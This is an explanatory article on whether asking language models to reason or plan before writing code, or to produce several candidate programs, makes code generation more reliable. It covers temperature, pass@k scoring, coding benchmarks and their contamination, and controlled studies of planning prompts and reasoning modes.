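# Getting more reliable code from language models by asking for reasoning and for several candidates

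## How code from a language model is requested and scored

Large language models can write computer programs from a description in plain English. Much of that code works, but some does not, and the same request can produce a correct program one time and a faulty one the next. Two techniques are meant to make the results more reliable. In the first, the model writes out its reasoning or a plan before it writes the program; researchers call this text a chain of thought. In the second, the model writes several complete programs, or candidates, for the same task, and a person or other software picks one. Both use more computing time than a single direct answer. Much of the early evidence for both comes from models far weaker than those of late 2026, so an important question is how much of it still holds.

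### One token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a run of spaces. Given all the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the output reaches an end marker. Each drawn token stays in the text, so every later probability depends on it.

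Two runs differ because of the random draw. Suppose that after the word `return` the model gives `sorted` a probability of 60%, `max` 30% and `heapq` 10%. About six runs in ten will sort the list, and the other four will start on a different algorithm, which the rest of the function will then follow.

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely token. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.2 the three options above become 97%, 3% and about 0.01%, so nearly every run begins the same way. At T = 0.8 they become 65%, 28% and 7%. The better setting depends on how many programs the user wants. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*.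 They found that, for one small version of Codex, 0.2 worked best with a single program per task and 0.8 worked best with a hundred. A low temperature suits a single program because it keeps the output close to the model's best guess, but a hundred programs sampled that way would be too similar to add much.

### Three ways to ask for the same function

In an invented example, the task is to write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list of numbers, or `None` if there isn't one. A direct request contains only that instruction. A model might answer with one line, `return sorted(numbers)[-2]`, which sorts the list and takes the second-to-last item. For the list 5, 5, 3 it returns 5, but the right answer is 3.

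A request for reasoning adds an instruction such as "first work out which cases the function must handle, then write it". The model might now write that repeated values count once and that a list with a single distinct value has no second-largest, and only then produce the code:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    distinct = sorted(set(numbers))
    return distinct[-2] if len(distinct) > 1 else None
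```

The sentence about repeated values works by the mechanism described above. It is already in the text when the model generates the code, and it makes tokens that handle repeats more probable. The reasoning may still be wrong, and the code may not follow it.

To get several programs, the user sends the direct request three times at a temperature above zero. Suppose candidate A is the faulty one-liner, B removes repeats but doesn't handle short lists, and C is the function printed above. They behave as follows.

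| Candidate | List 1, 2, 3 | List 5, 5, 3 | List 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | error |
| B | 2 | 3 | error |
| C | 2 | 3 | `None` |

The candidates now include a correct program, which the direct request did not produce. But a user who tests them on only the first list gets 2 from all three and has no reason to prefer C.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

To compare ways of requesting code, researchers run each program on hidden tests, which are pairs of inputs and expected outputs withheld from the model. A program counts as correct if it passes them all. Very different programs can do the same job, so comparing a program's text with a reference solution is simpler but less reliable. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did.

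Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a single submitted program solves. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, recommend watching pass@1 because it is closest to what a user of a coding tool experiences. Pass@k, also called coverage, is the share of tasks that at least one of k candidate programs solves.

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k programs per task and check whether any of them passes, but the result varies a lot from one trial to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead drew a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and computed for each task

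pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over the tasks. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick k that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random handful of k contains no correct program.

If 3 of 10 programs are correct (n = 10, c = 3), pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose k = 5 of the 10 programs, and 21 of them include no correct program, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler formula 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 0.83. It underestimates pass@5 on average because it treats the measured 30% as the exact success rate.

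The rise from 0.30 for pass@1 to 0.92 for pass@5 does not help a person who receives five programs and cannot tell which are right. That person has to submit one of them, and a blind pick succeeds with probability 0.30, the same as if the model had written only one program. Chen, Tworek and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows the tests in advance and picks the best of the k programs. Pass@k therefore measures the chance that at least one of the k programs is correct, but users, who have no such oracle, still have to choose which one to submit.

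Pass@1 also doesn't show how much extra attempts would help. Two models can both have a pass@1 of 30%, but pass@5 is 83% for a model that solves every task 30% of the time and still 30% for one that always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the others. Real models differ in this way. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for a range of models that each made twenty attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as retail orders and insurance cases. These are not coding tasks, but the scoring is the same. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model Kimi-K3 had almost equal pass@1, at 58.3% and 57.4%, but pass@20 was 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 93.9% for Kimi-K3. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all twenty attempts at 231 tasks, and Kimi-K3 did so at only 68. Extra attempts therefore help far more with Kimi-K3, provided somebody can recognise the successful ones.

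### The gap in Codex, and since

The Codex models of 2021 are the standard example of the gap between sampling one program and sampling many. *CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested one of them, code-cushman-001, on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. The model solved 33.5% of the tasks with one program and 77.4% with at least one of a hundred. A stronger Codex model, code-davinci-002, went from 47.0% to 92.1%. The original Codex paper gives an idea of how much of this gain a user could get without the hidden tests. A specially trained version, Codex-S, solved 37.7% with one program and 77.5% with at least one of a hundred. Submitting the candidate whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, in effect the most probable one under the model, solved 44.5%, which recovers about 7 of the 40 points. Later methods, which run the candidates and compare their behaviour, do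 better.

Current models still show a gap between one attempt and several, though it is narrower where the first attempt usually works. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) covers 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a numerical method for simulating physical structures. GPT-6 Astra solved 82.4% of the tasks in one attempt and 93.5% at least once in three attempts, but only 68.8% all three times. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 were 78.8%, 90.6% and 65.9%.

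### The benchmarks

Nearly all the evidence on both techniques comes from a small number of public task collections.

- HumanEval consists of 164 hand-written Python functions to complete, with 7.7 tests each on average. OpenAI published it with Codex in 2021.
- MBPP, from Google in the same year, has 974 short Python exercises. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used a cleaned-up set of 427, with about three tests each.
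- HumanEval+ and MBPP+ keep the original kind of task and add many more tests, which catch wrong programs that the first tests let through. They have 164 and 378 tasks, according to *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026).
- HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro make each task a two-step one: the model solves the base problem and then has to use its own solution inside a harder one. They come from *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (2024).
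- BigCodeBench has 1,140 practical tasks, about 150 of which form a hard subset. The programs have to call functions from 139 software libraries, as LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, describes it. One variant supplies a detailed specification, the other a brief instruction.
- CodeContests takes competitive programming problems from the website Codeforces. The 165 problems that Chen, Zhang and colleagues used have about 204 tests each. Code-davinci-002 solved 0.7% of them with one program and 13.9% with at least one of a thousand.
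- LiveCodeBench draws on three contest sites and records when each problem appeared, so that researchers can test a model on problems newer than its training data. The latest release has 1,055 problems, from May 2023 to April 2025.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the whole code base as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, meaning a set of edits. The patch has to make certain failing tests pass without breaking others. Brand and Denain put about 90% of the tasks at under an hour's work for an experienced engineer.

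Strong models have nearly solved most of these benchmarks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review from August, reports that leading models score at least 95% on HumanEval and MBPP, and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the tasks. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies, treats HumanEval, MBPP and their "+" versions as useful only for comparison with earlier work. On the *LiveCodeBench* (2026) leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models, Claude Fable 5.1 had 90.5% in September, against 43.4% for GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. Hard problems account for much of the remaining error. Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Vals AI no longer runs either benchmark on new models.

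BigCodeBench and the Pro versions leave more room for improvement. *Vibe Coding* describes scores on BigCodeBench as still far below the human baseline of 97%. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), four reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace without being told to, scored between 76.0% and 77.1% on HumanEval Pro. One of them was Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, so this range doesn't show what the strongest models would score.

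### Why a gain from 2023 says little about a model of 2026

The selection method in *CODET* raised code-davinci-002's score on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%, a gain of 18.8 points. A model that starts at 95% can gain at most five points, and some of those depend on faulty tasks.

Some models have also memorised the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, given one HumanEval problem and allowed to keep generating, answered it and then wrote out the next problems in the test set word for word, with their reference solutions and an original spelling mistake. Across the benchmark, 96% of the tasks leaked in this way. The model scored 100 on HumanEval, but only 3.66 when leaked tasks earned no credit. The lower score may well understate the model's ability, because a model can memorise a problem that it could also solve. The leak was far smaller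 in some other models (9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base). When a model can recite the solution, asking it for a plan or a second candidate adds little.

SWE-bench Verified has a related problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently. In 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, engineers found faults in the tests or the description that made the task extremely difficult or impossible to pass. For example, one test required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, failing only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Lucky guesses could explain some of these passes, but familiarity with the published fixes more likely explains many of them, because every model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original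 fix or details of the problem text for some tasks.

The effect of a prompting technique also depends on the model. In 2023, telling GPT-3.5 to reason first changed what it did. A 2026 reasoning model already reasons first, so comparing that instruction with a "direct" request no longer compares reasoning with no reasoning. Kadam re-ran ten techniques for improving code, including planning, on four recent models. The techniques were aimed mainly at code quality, but Kadam also measured correctness. On the two models that did best with a plain request, almost every technique lowered pass@1 on HumanEval+, in one case by nearly ten points. On contest problems that appeared after the models' training had ended, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error.

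## Asking an ordinary model to reason or plan before it writes code

An ordinary model, as opposed to a reasoning model, usually starts writing code immediately, but a prompt can get it to reason or plan first. The loosest prompt adds one sentence and lets the model decide how to do so, while the strictest specifies the form of the plan, including its loops.

### One task under four prompts

In an invented example, the task is to write `busy_minutes(meetings)`. The function takes a list of meetings, each a pair of start and end times in minutes after midnight, and returns the number of minutes when at least one meeting is on. For (0, 30) and (20, 50), the answer is 50 because the ten shared minutes count once.

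The simplest prompt is the task followed by "Let's think step by step". Before the code, the model might now write:

> A meeting lasts from its start to its end. Meetings can overlap, and shared minutes count once. Sorting the meetings by start time allows a single pass through the list that adds only the minutes not yet covered.

The prompt doesn't control how long the model's reasoning or plan is, or which questions it settles. The model could instead digress into how to handle meetings that run past midnight.

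A second method is to show the model worked examples with reasoning. The prompt opens with a few solved tasks and stops where the new reasoning should begin:

```text
Task: return the longest word in a sentence.
Reasoning: Split the sentence at the spaces. Go through the words
and keep the longest so far. Return it.
Code: def longest_word(sentence): ...
```

Task: return the minutes with at least one meeting on.
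Reasoning:
```

The most likely continuation is a few sentences in the same style, then code. Researchers call a prompt with solved examples "few-shot" and one without them "zero-shot". Solved examples often help even when they contain no reasoning, so a fair test of whether the reasoning helps should compare solved examples with and without it.

Self-planning splits the job into two requests. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*, first have the model write a numbered plan, guided by a few sample plans. Each step is one sub-task, begins with a verb and stays at a high level. "Check if a number is prime" is a good step by their rules, and an explanation of how to test for divisors is too much. For the meetings, the plan could be:

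1. Sort the meetings by start time.
2. Merge the meetings that overlap.
3. Add up the lengths of the merged meetings.

The second request contains the task and this plan, and the model answers with the program.

*Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced structured chain of thought, which also takes two requests but makes the plan more like code. The plan first states the inputs and outputs, then uses sequence, branch and loop, the three structures from which any program can be built.

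```text
Input: meetings: list of (start, end) pairs
Output: total: int
1: sort meetings by start; set total and covered_until to 0
2: for each start, end in meetings:
3:     if end is later than covered_until:
4:         add end - max(start, covered_until) to total
5:         set covered_until to end
6: return total
```

The indentation shows that lines 3 to 5 repeat for every meeting. A plain numbered list often leaves it unclear where a loop ends, and Li, Li and colleagues blame some wrong programs on that ambiguity.

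A tidy plan can still be wrong. Suppose the model had written the loop like this:

```text
2: for each start, end in meetings:
3:     if start is earlier than covered_until:
4:         add end - covered_until to total
5:     else: add end - start to total
6:     set covered_until to end
```

The program then follows line by line:

```python
def busy_minutes(meetings):
    total, covered_until = 0, 0
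    for start, end in sorted(meetings):
        if start < covered_until:
            total += end - covered_until
        else:
            total += end - start
        covered_until = end
    return total
```

The code returns the correct 50 for (0, 30) and (20, 50). For (0, 60) and (10, 20), where the second meeting falls inside the first, it adds 20 − 60 and returns 20 instead of 60. The code follows the plan correctly, but the plan has no case for one meeting inside another.

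*Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing for Code Generation* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a cruder example, in which the task is to check whether a number is divisible by 11. The plan in the reasoning is to add up the digits repeatedly, which is a test for divisibility by 9, and the code follows that plan. It therefore rejects 11, whose digits add up to 2. The paper also shows an alternative, written without reasoning, that checks the remainder after division by 11.

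### What the factorisation predicts

The usual way to write down what these prompts do is

P(code | task) ≈ P(reasoning | task) × P(code | task, reasoning)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes this reasoning, and the second is the probability that it writes this program given that reasoning. Jiang and colleagues give the exact version, in which the right-hand side is a sum over every plan the model could have written. The ≈ is there because they then keep only the term for the most probable plan.

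A user cares about whether the program is correct, so it helps to sort the plans into right and wrong ones:

P(correct) = P(right plan) × P(correct | right plan) + P(wrong plan) × P(correct | wrong plan)

Suppose a hypothetical model codes correctly 90% of the time from a right plan and 10% of the time from a wrong one. If it solves 60% of tasks when asked directly, planning helps only if more than 62.5% of its plans are right. If it already solves 85% directly, that threshold rises to nearly 94%. So planning should help most on tasks the model often fails, and mediocre plans can do a lot of harm to a model that already codes well. Wrong reasoning should usually be worse than none, because the code tends to follow it. The harm is limited because the model also sees the task and may depart from the plan. Li, Li and colleagues encourage this by warning in the second prompt that the plan may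 contain errors.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, put the same idea in terms of information. Write X for the task, C for the reasoning and Y for the correct code. The value of the reasoning is then

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

where H measures uncertainty: how unsure one is of the code given the task alone, minus how unsure one remains after reading the reasoning as well. Jin and colleagues add that bad reasoning can make this negative. Strictly it can't, because extra information never increases uncertainty on average for a reader who makes perfect use of it, and such a reader would ignore a useless plan. Models are not such readers. Jin and colleagues also don't calculate the quantity; they use pass@1 and token counts as stand-ins. The simpler calculation with right and wrong plans is therefore the more useful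 guide to their results.

### The experiments of 2023

Jiang and colleagues came close to measuring the two factors separately. On HumanEval, code-davinci-002, the stronger Codex model, had a pass@1 of 48.1% with the task alone, 52.6% with solved examples, 53.9% with examples that included detailed reasoning, and 60.3% with its own plan. When the researchers instead supplied plans derived from the reference solutions, the score rose to 74.4%. By that measure, faulty planning lowered the score by about 14 points, and a quarter of the tasks failed even with a good plan. The 14 points may be an overestimate, since a plan made from the answer can contain hints that a planner would not have.

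As the formula predicts, planning also helped more on harder tasks. Jiang and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups by difficulty, using GPT-4's ratings and a manual check. A plan added 6 points on the easiest group and 19 on each of the two harder ones.

Smaller models planned badly. The 13-billion-parameter code-cushman-001 fell from 34.0% to 30.1% when it followed its own plans but rose to 44.9% with plans from code-davinci-002, so it could use better plans than it could write. The stronger text-davinci-003 scored 65.4% with either its own plans or code-davinci-002's, compared with 55.1% without a plan.

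In the same experiments, prompting with "Let's think step by step" scored 18.0%, thirty points below asking directly. When Jiang and colleagues used the same sentence but split the reasoning and the code into two requests, the score rose to 50.6%. The low score probably had more to do with the difficulty of getting a finished program from an early completion model in a single request than with the quality of its reasoning.

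Li, Li and colleagues tested the March 2023 GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. On HumanEval, it solved 49.73% of tasks with no examples and 52.47% with three. Adding plain reasoning to the examples raised this to 53.29%, a gain of only 0.82 points, while structured reasoning raised it to 60.64%. The improvement of "up to 13.79%" reported in the paper is the relative gain of structured over plain reasoning on HumanEval. In percentage points, that gain is 7.35 on HumanEval, 5.15 on MBPP and 3.55 on a set of C++ tasks.

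Loops and branches account for about 5 of the 7.35 points. When Li, Li and colleagues kept the two requests and the statement of inputs and outputs but went back to plain reasoning, the score was 55.67%. The other 2.4 points could come from the input and output lines, the split into two requests, or the difference in temperature. The structured method wrote its code at temperature 0, while the methods it was compared with used 0.8, which puts them at a disadvantage when only one program counts.

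Both groups found that too much detail hurts. Li, Li and colleagues tried full pseudocode in place of the structured plan and got 55.23%. Jiang and colleagues cut their plans to a few keywords and got 61.5%, slightly more than with the full plan. They argue that line-by-line reasoning is about as hard to get right as the code, so it doesn't make the problem easier. A short plan lets the model work out the details later, one at a time.

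Planning also raised pass@1 much more than it raised coverage. In Jiang and colleagues' test, its lead over a direct request shrank from 12.2 points with one program to 1.3 with ten. Those ten programs had to share one plan, but Li, Li and colleagues gave each program its own plan, and the lead over plain reasoning still shrank from 7.35 points with one program to 1.80 with five. Many of the tasks that planning helped with were ones the model could have solved without a plan in a few more attempts.

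*CodeCoT* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) reports a different problem. Reasoning can push the HumanEval score below that of a plain request, because the model gets the logic right but then writes code that breaks the rules of the language and won't run. The paper cites three earlier papers for the lower score, but in its own test with ChatGPT, adding reasoning to the examples raised pass@1 from 67.7% to 69.5%. It classifies 36% of the programs that failed after reasoning as "SyntaxError", but that category includes every failure other than a wrong answer, even programs that start normally and crash halfway, so actual syntax errors may have been a small part of the 36%.

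To fix this, they had the model write tests along with the program, run them, and repair the code for up to five rounds, which raised the score to 79.3%. Repair without the reasoning reached only 70.1%, perhaps because the model's tests were wrong more often, and repairing a correct program to pass a wrong test can break it. The known correct solution passed the model's tests on 67.1% of tasks with reasoning and 47.0% without.

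### Six models and twelve languages

The early experiments used models that are now obsolete. Jin and colleagues tested six models, most of them newer: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Qwen3-Coder (30 and 480 billion), and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5. The Python tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP, BigCodeBench and three less common collections, MHPP (210 harder, hand-written problems), OpenEval (178 problems) and CodeHarmony (153 problems). A translated version of HumanEval covered 12 programming languages. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

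| Added to the task | Written by | Six Python benchmarks, mean of all models | 12 languages, mean of all models | 12 languages, GPT-5 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 54.10 | 71.26 | 85.52 |
| "Let's think step by step" | the model itself | 52.03 | 72.43 | 86.15 |
| Self-planning | GPT-5-Mini | 57.60 | 77.24 | 83.54 |
| Structured plan | GPT-5-Mini | 56.65 | 76.47 | 84.06 |
| Long reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | 58.86 | 78.12 | 83.33 |

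The second column matters more than the scores because it shows which model wrote the plan or reasoning. GPT-5-Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5, wrote all the plans, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length, wrote the long reasoning. "Self-planning" is a misnomer here, because the planner and the coder are different models. GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen were getting help from a much stronger model. GPT-3.5 solved 68.29% of HumanEval alone and 95.73% with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the same as GPT-5 alone. The improvement mostly reflects DeepSeek-R1's ability, and shows only that GPT-3.5 can turn a worked-out solution into Python.

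Averaged over the models, the gains on the Python benchmarks were between 2.6 and 4.8 points, less than the "5–12%" in the paper's summary. Most of the gains came from the weak models. Long reasoning raised GPT-3.5's score by 12.7 points and GPT-5's by 1.5, and lowered the largest Qwen's by 0.1. It scored an average of 1.3 points higher than self-planning, but used about ten times as many tokens as the plans (2,000 to 7,000 per problem, against 200 to 700).

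The effect of planning also depended on the difficulty of the tasks, as it had in 2023. On the harder MHPP benchmark, GPT-5-Mini's self-planning raised GPT-3.5's score from 23.81% to 52.38%, and even GPT-5's from 57.14% to 68.10%. On MBPP, whose tasks are elementary, the same kind of plan lowered the scores of four of the six models.

Only the "step by step" row shows models using their own reasoning. Jin and colleagues conclude that the phrase lowers every model's score, but their table prints two pairs of averages the wrong way round. Going by the individual scores, the two weakest models gained about a point each, and the other four lost between 0.7 and 5.8. (Recalculating all the means changes none of them by more than 0.4 points and doesn't affect their order.) The two Qwen3 models lost the most, and more than half of each loss comes from BigCodeBench, where both dropped from 31.76%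 to 14.19%. Jin and colleagues attribute the harm to spurious logic in the reasoning, but identical drops in two models of such different sizes could also have another cause, such as trouble extracting the program from a longer answer. Across the 12 languages, the phrase gained about one point on average, so its effect changes sign between sets of tasks and isn't very reliable.

On the 12-language test, GPT-5's score fell from 85.52% without outside guidance to between 83% and 84% with it. The scores are consistent with 80 tasks per language, or 960 in all, which would make the loss 14 to 21 tasks. Another run could shrink a loss that small, though the score fell with all three kinds of guidance. The formula also predicts a loss when a strong coder works from a weaker planner's notes. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so even its "direct" score includes reasoning.

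Jin and colleagues also report that plans helped more in statically typed languages such as Java, where a compiler checks the kind of each value before the program runs, than in dynamically typed ones such as Python. The gains from self-planning were 7.0 points in statically typed languages and 4.5 in dynamically typed ones. They say this is because type rules leave less uncertainty about the code. But elsewhere in the paper they argue that reasoning helps most where uncertainty is high, which would predict the opposite.

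### How the same plan fails in different models

Jin and colleagues tested the effect of model size by giving identical structured plans to a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Across three such pairs and four benchmarks, they found 174 tasks that only one model in a pair solved. The larger model solved 117 of these and the smaller one solved 57.

GPT-5 beat GPT-3.5 by 46 to 14, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 beat the 7-billion one by 50 to 23, but the two Qwen3 models were nearly even at 21 to 20. Larger models usually win without a plan too, so these counts don't isolate the ability to follow one, and the errors are more informative.

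About 61% were mistakes with data types or boundaries. In one task, the program had to insert an element into a sorted list, and the plan said to shift the later elements to the right. GPT-3.5 shifted them without first making the list longer, and the program crashed. GPT-5, the stronger model, followed the same plan but added a slot at the end before shifting. The plan was correct but left out that step.

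In another 21%, the reasoning was sound but the program didn't match it because of a practical error, such as a missing import or an inconsistent variable name. The smaller model made the error in 32 of these 37 cases. One of the five exceptions was a task on multiplying fractions, where the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 used a cleverer method that needed Python's `math` library but didn't import it. The 7-billion-parameter model used a plainer method, included the import, and passed.

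In 13% of cases, the program ran but its logic was incomplete. For example, when asked for the second-smallest element of a list, the smaller Qwen2.5 model left out the plan's final check for lists whose elements are all equal.

### What a bad plan costs

In the most direct test of the formula, Jin and colleagues kept the template fixed and changed the planner, comparing structured plans by GPT-5-Mini with plans by a 7-billion-parameter model trained specially to write them. Over the 12 languages, mean pass@1 was 71.94% with no plan, 69.17% with the small model's plans and 76.67% with GPT-5-Mini's. (The first figure differs from the one in the table because this comparison gives extra weight to the dynamically typed languages.) The template was therefore not enough by itself, since the small model's plans used it and led to worse results than no plan.

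GPT-5-Mini's plans were also longer, averaging 380 tokens against 150, so the test can't separate the quality of the plans from their level of detail. Still, the relative strength of planner and coder seems to matter. GPT-3.5, the weakest coder on these tasks, gained about one point on average even from the small model's plans. The other five coders all scored lower with those plans, GPT-5 by more than four points. Jin and colleagues suggest that larger models can filter out poor guidance, but the size of GPT-5's loss suggests it did little filtering.

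This doesn't show whether planning helps someone with a single model, which has to write its own plan. The experiments of Li, Huang and colleagues come closer to that situation, since one model writes both the plan and the code. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from the end of 2024, solved 85.61% of HumanEval directly. Its own structured plans raised this to 90.98% and "step by step" prompting to 90.85%, but self-planning lowered it to 80.37%. On the easier MBPP tasks it scored 88.99% directly, and all three methods lowered the score: "step by step" by 4 points, self-planning by 8 and structured plans by 10. Some of the loss may be an artefact of the 300-token limit on each plan and program, which a wordy model can reach.

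### Reasoning only for the harder tasks

RoutingGen, a system built by Li, Huang and colleagues, has the coding model write a plan only for complex tasks. A small model, Qwen3-8B, reads each task and labels it simple or complex. For a simple task, the coding model gets three solved examples and writes the program without planning first. For a complex task, it first writes a short plan in two parts. The "specification" gives the inputs, the outputs and their constraints, and the "idea" gives the core of the algorithm and estimates how its running time grows with the input. The model then writes the code in response to a second request.

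The paper illustrates the difference from a structured plan with the task of checking whether two words use the same letters. The structured plan checks that each letter of the second word occurs in the first. It never checks the other direction, so it would accept "abcd" and "abc". The "idea" is to turn both words into sets of letters and compare the sets, which takes one line of code and covers both directions. One hand-picked example proves little, but removing parts of the plan also lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy. Without the specification, its score on HumanEval fell from 92.07% to 88.17%. Without the idea, its score on the 50 Python tasks of McEval, a multilingual benchmark, fell from 67.20% to 59.20%.

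On MBPP, routing raised DeepSeek-V3's score to 90.21%, from 80.70% when it wrote the two-part plan for every task. The classifier labeled 64% of those tasks simple. The model scored 89.23% with solved examples and no plan, so most of the gain came from not planning. On HumanEval, where the classifier labeled two thirds of the tasks complex, routing scored 91.83% and planning every task scored 92.07%. RoutingGen used 46% fewer tokens on average than methods that plan every task, but solved examples without a plan would use even fewer.

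A router depends on its difficulty labels, but difficulty is vague. When Li, Huang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o as the classifier, the labels changed for 23% of the tasks in both HumanEval and MBPP. The scores moved by half a point or less, which they take as a sign of robustness. But they ran the check with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which scores almost the same on HumanEval whether it plans every task (73.14%) or none (72.68%), so nearly any labels would have given similar scores. DeepSeek-V3 would have been a harder test, because it lost more than eight points on MBPP when it planned every task.

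The choice of baseline can easily inflate a result. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 45.95% of HumanEval when given only the task, 72.68% when also given three solved examples, and 73.51% with RoutingGen. RoutingGen's gain is almost 28 points over the bare task but less than one point over the prompt with examples.

### Stating objectives instead of steps

Another response keeps the two requests but changes what the model writes in the first. Yeo, Hwang and Ma, in *Chain of Grounded Objectives*, have it list what the program must achieve and leave out how. The instruction is essentially "Write objectives for the problem", and the answer reads like the comments that programmers put above a function. For the meetings task it might be:

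- Count each minute once, however many meetings cover it.
- Handle meetings that lie inside other meetings.
- Return 0 for an empty list.

A list of objectives contains no algorithm that could be wrong. An objective can still be missing or mistaken, but a list like this would have exposed the fault in the plan for `busy_minutes`, which had plausible steps but left out the requirement. Yeo and colleagues give a different reason, which is that models have seen a great many such comments next to working code during training.

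On HumanEval, objectives raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, an open model from Meta, from 54.4% to 62.4%, and self-planning raised it to 60.1%. The 70-billion version scored 76.9% when prompted directly, 80.3% with objectives and 79.5% with a plan. Objectives did only slightly better than planning, and not in every test. On LiveCodeBench's contest problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored higher with plans (30.0%) than with objectives (28.0%), while the 70-billion version scored 48.3% with plans and 49.0% with objectives. A small model may need the steps spelled out, but a two-point gap on 400 problems is weak evidence for that.

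The stronger argument for objectives is that they take fewer tokens. On LiveCodeBench, the larger Llama wrote 187 tokens of objectives per problem, compared with 855 for a method that used requirements and pseudocode. Replacing "objectives" with "requirements" in the instruction changed the scores by about a point or less, so the exact word doesn't seem to matter.

On LiveCodeBench's 90 hard problems, GPT-3.5 solved 20.0% directly. Every prompt based on steps lowered that, to between 15.6% and 17.8%, while objectives raised it to 24.4%. In the other experiments, planning helped most on the harder tasks. The hard problems here differ in that they are beyond the model most of the time, and a model that can't find the algorithm will write a wrong plan and then follow it. The formula allows for both outcomes, because the effect of planning depends on how often the plan is right. But these differences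 amount to only a few problems. GPT-3.5 solved about 18 directly, 15 with its own plan and 22 with objectives. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters solved about 15, 14 and 16, and its best result, 18, came from "Let's think step by step".

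## What reasoning adds in models trained to reason

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt did little for ordinary models and sometimes made their results worse. A reasoning model doesn't need the sentence, because its developer has trained it to write a long reasoning trace before it answers. During training, the model typically attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, such as coding tasks with tests. The training raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts, including the reasoning. Many smaller models learn by imitating a larger model's traces, a method called distillation. Special markers show where the trace begins and ends, so software can separate it from the answer and count its tokens.

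This training also lets a model try a plan on an example, find a fault and switch to another plan before it writes the final program. An ordinary model that has written a bad plan will usually follow it.

The cleanest way to measure what the reasoning trace contributes is to run the same model with and without it, because a reasoning model and an ordinary one also differ in size and training data. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B lets users switch reasoning off, in which case the software inserts an empty trace and the model goes straight to the answer. The test is imperfect because the model can still reason a little inside its answer, and it may be worse at answering directly than a model built to do so.

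The strongest models of late 2026 don't let users turn reasoning off. Thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. OpenAI offers no "none" setting for GPT-6 Astra, and the lowest setting for Gemini 4 Argon is "low", according to Google's *Thinking*. A few recent models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, can still run without reasoning, but the controlled studies below used models much weaker than today's best. Most were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the commercial ones date from 2025.

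### The same model with reasoning on and off

*Does More Thinking Pay Off?* compares Qwen3-32B's thinking and non-thinking modes on 866 Python tasks from HumanEval Pro, MBPP Pro and BugsInPy, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects. The researchers ran every task five times in each mode, at a temperature of 0.6, and scored every run.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Runs with a significant gain | Median thinking tokens |
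|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 164 | 71.1% | 76.5% | 2 of 5 | 3,318 |
| MBPP Pro | 374 | 68.1% | 69.5% | 0 of 5 | 2,221 |
| BugsInPy | 328 | 3.5% | 7.9% | 4 of 5 | 3,469 |

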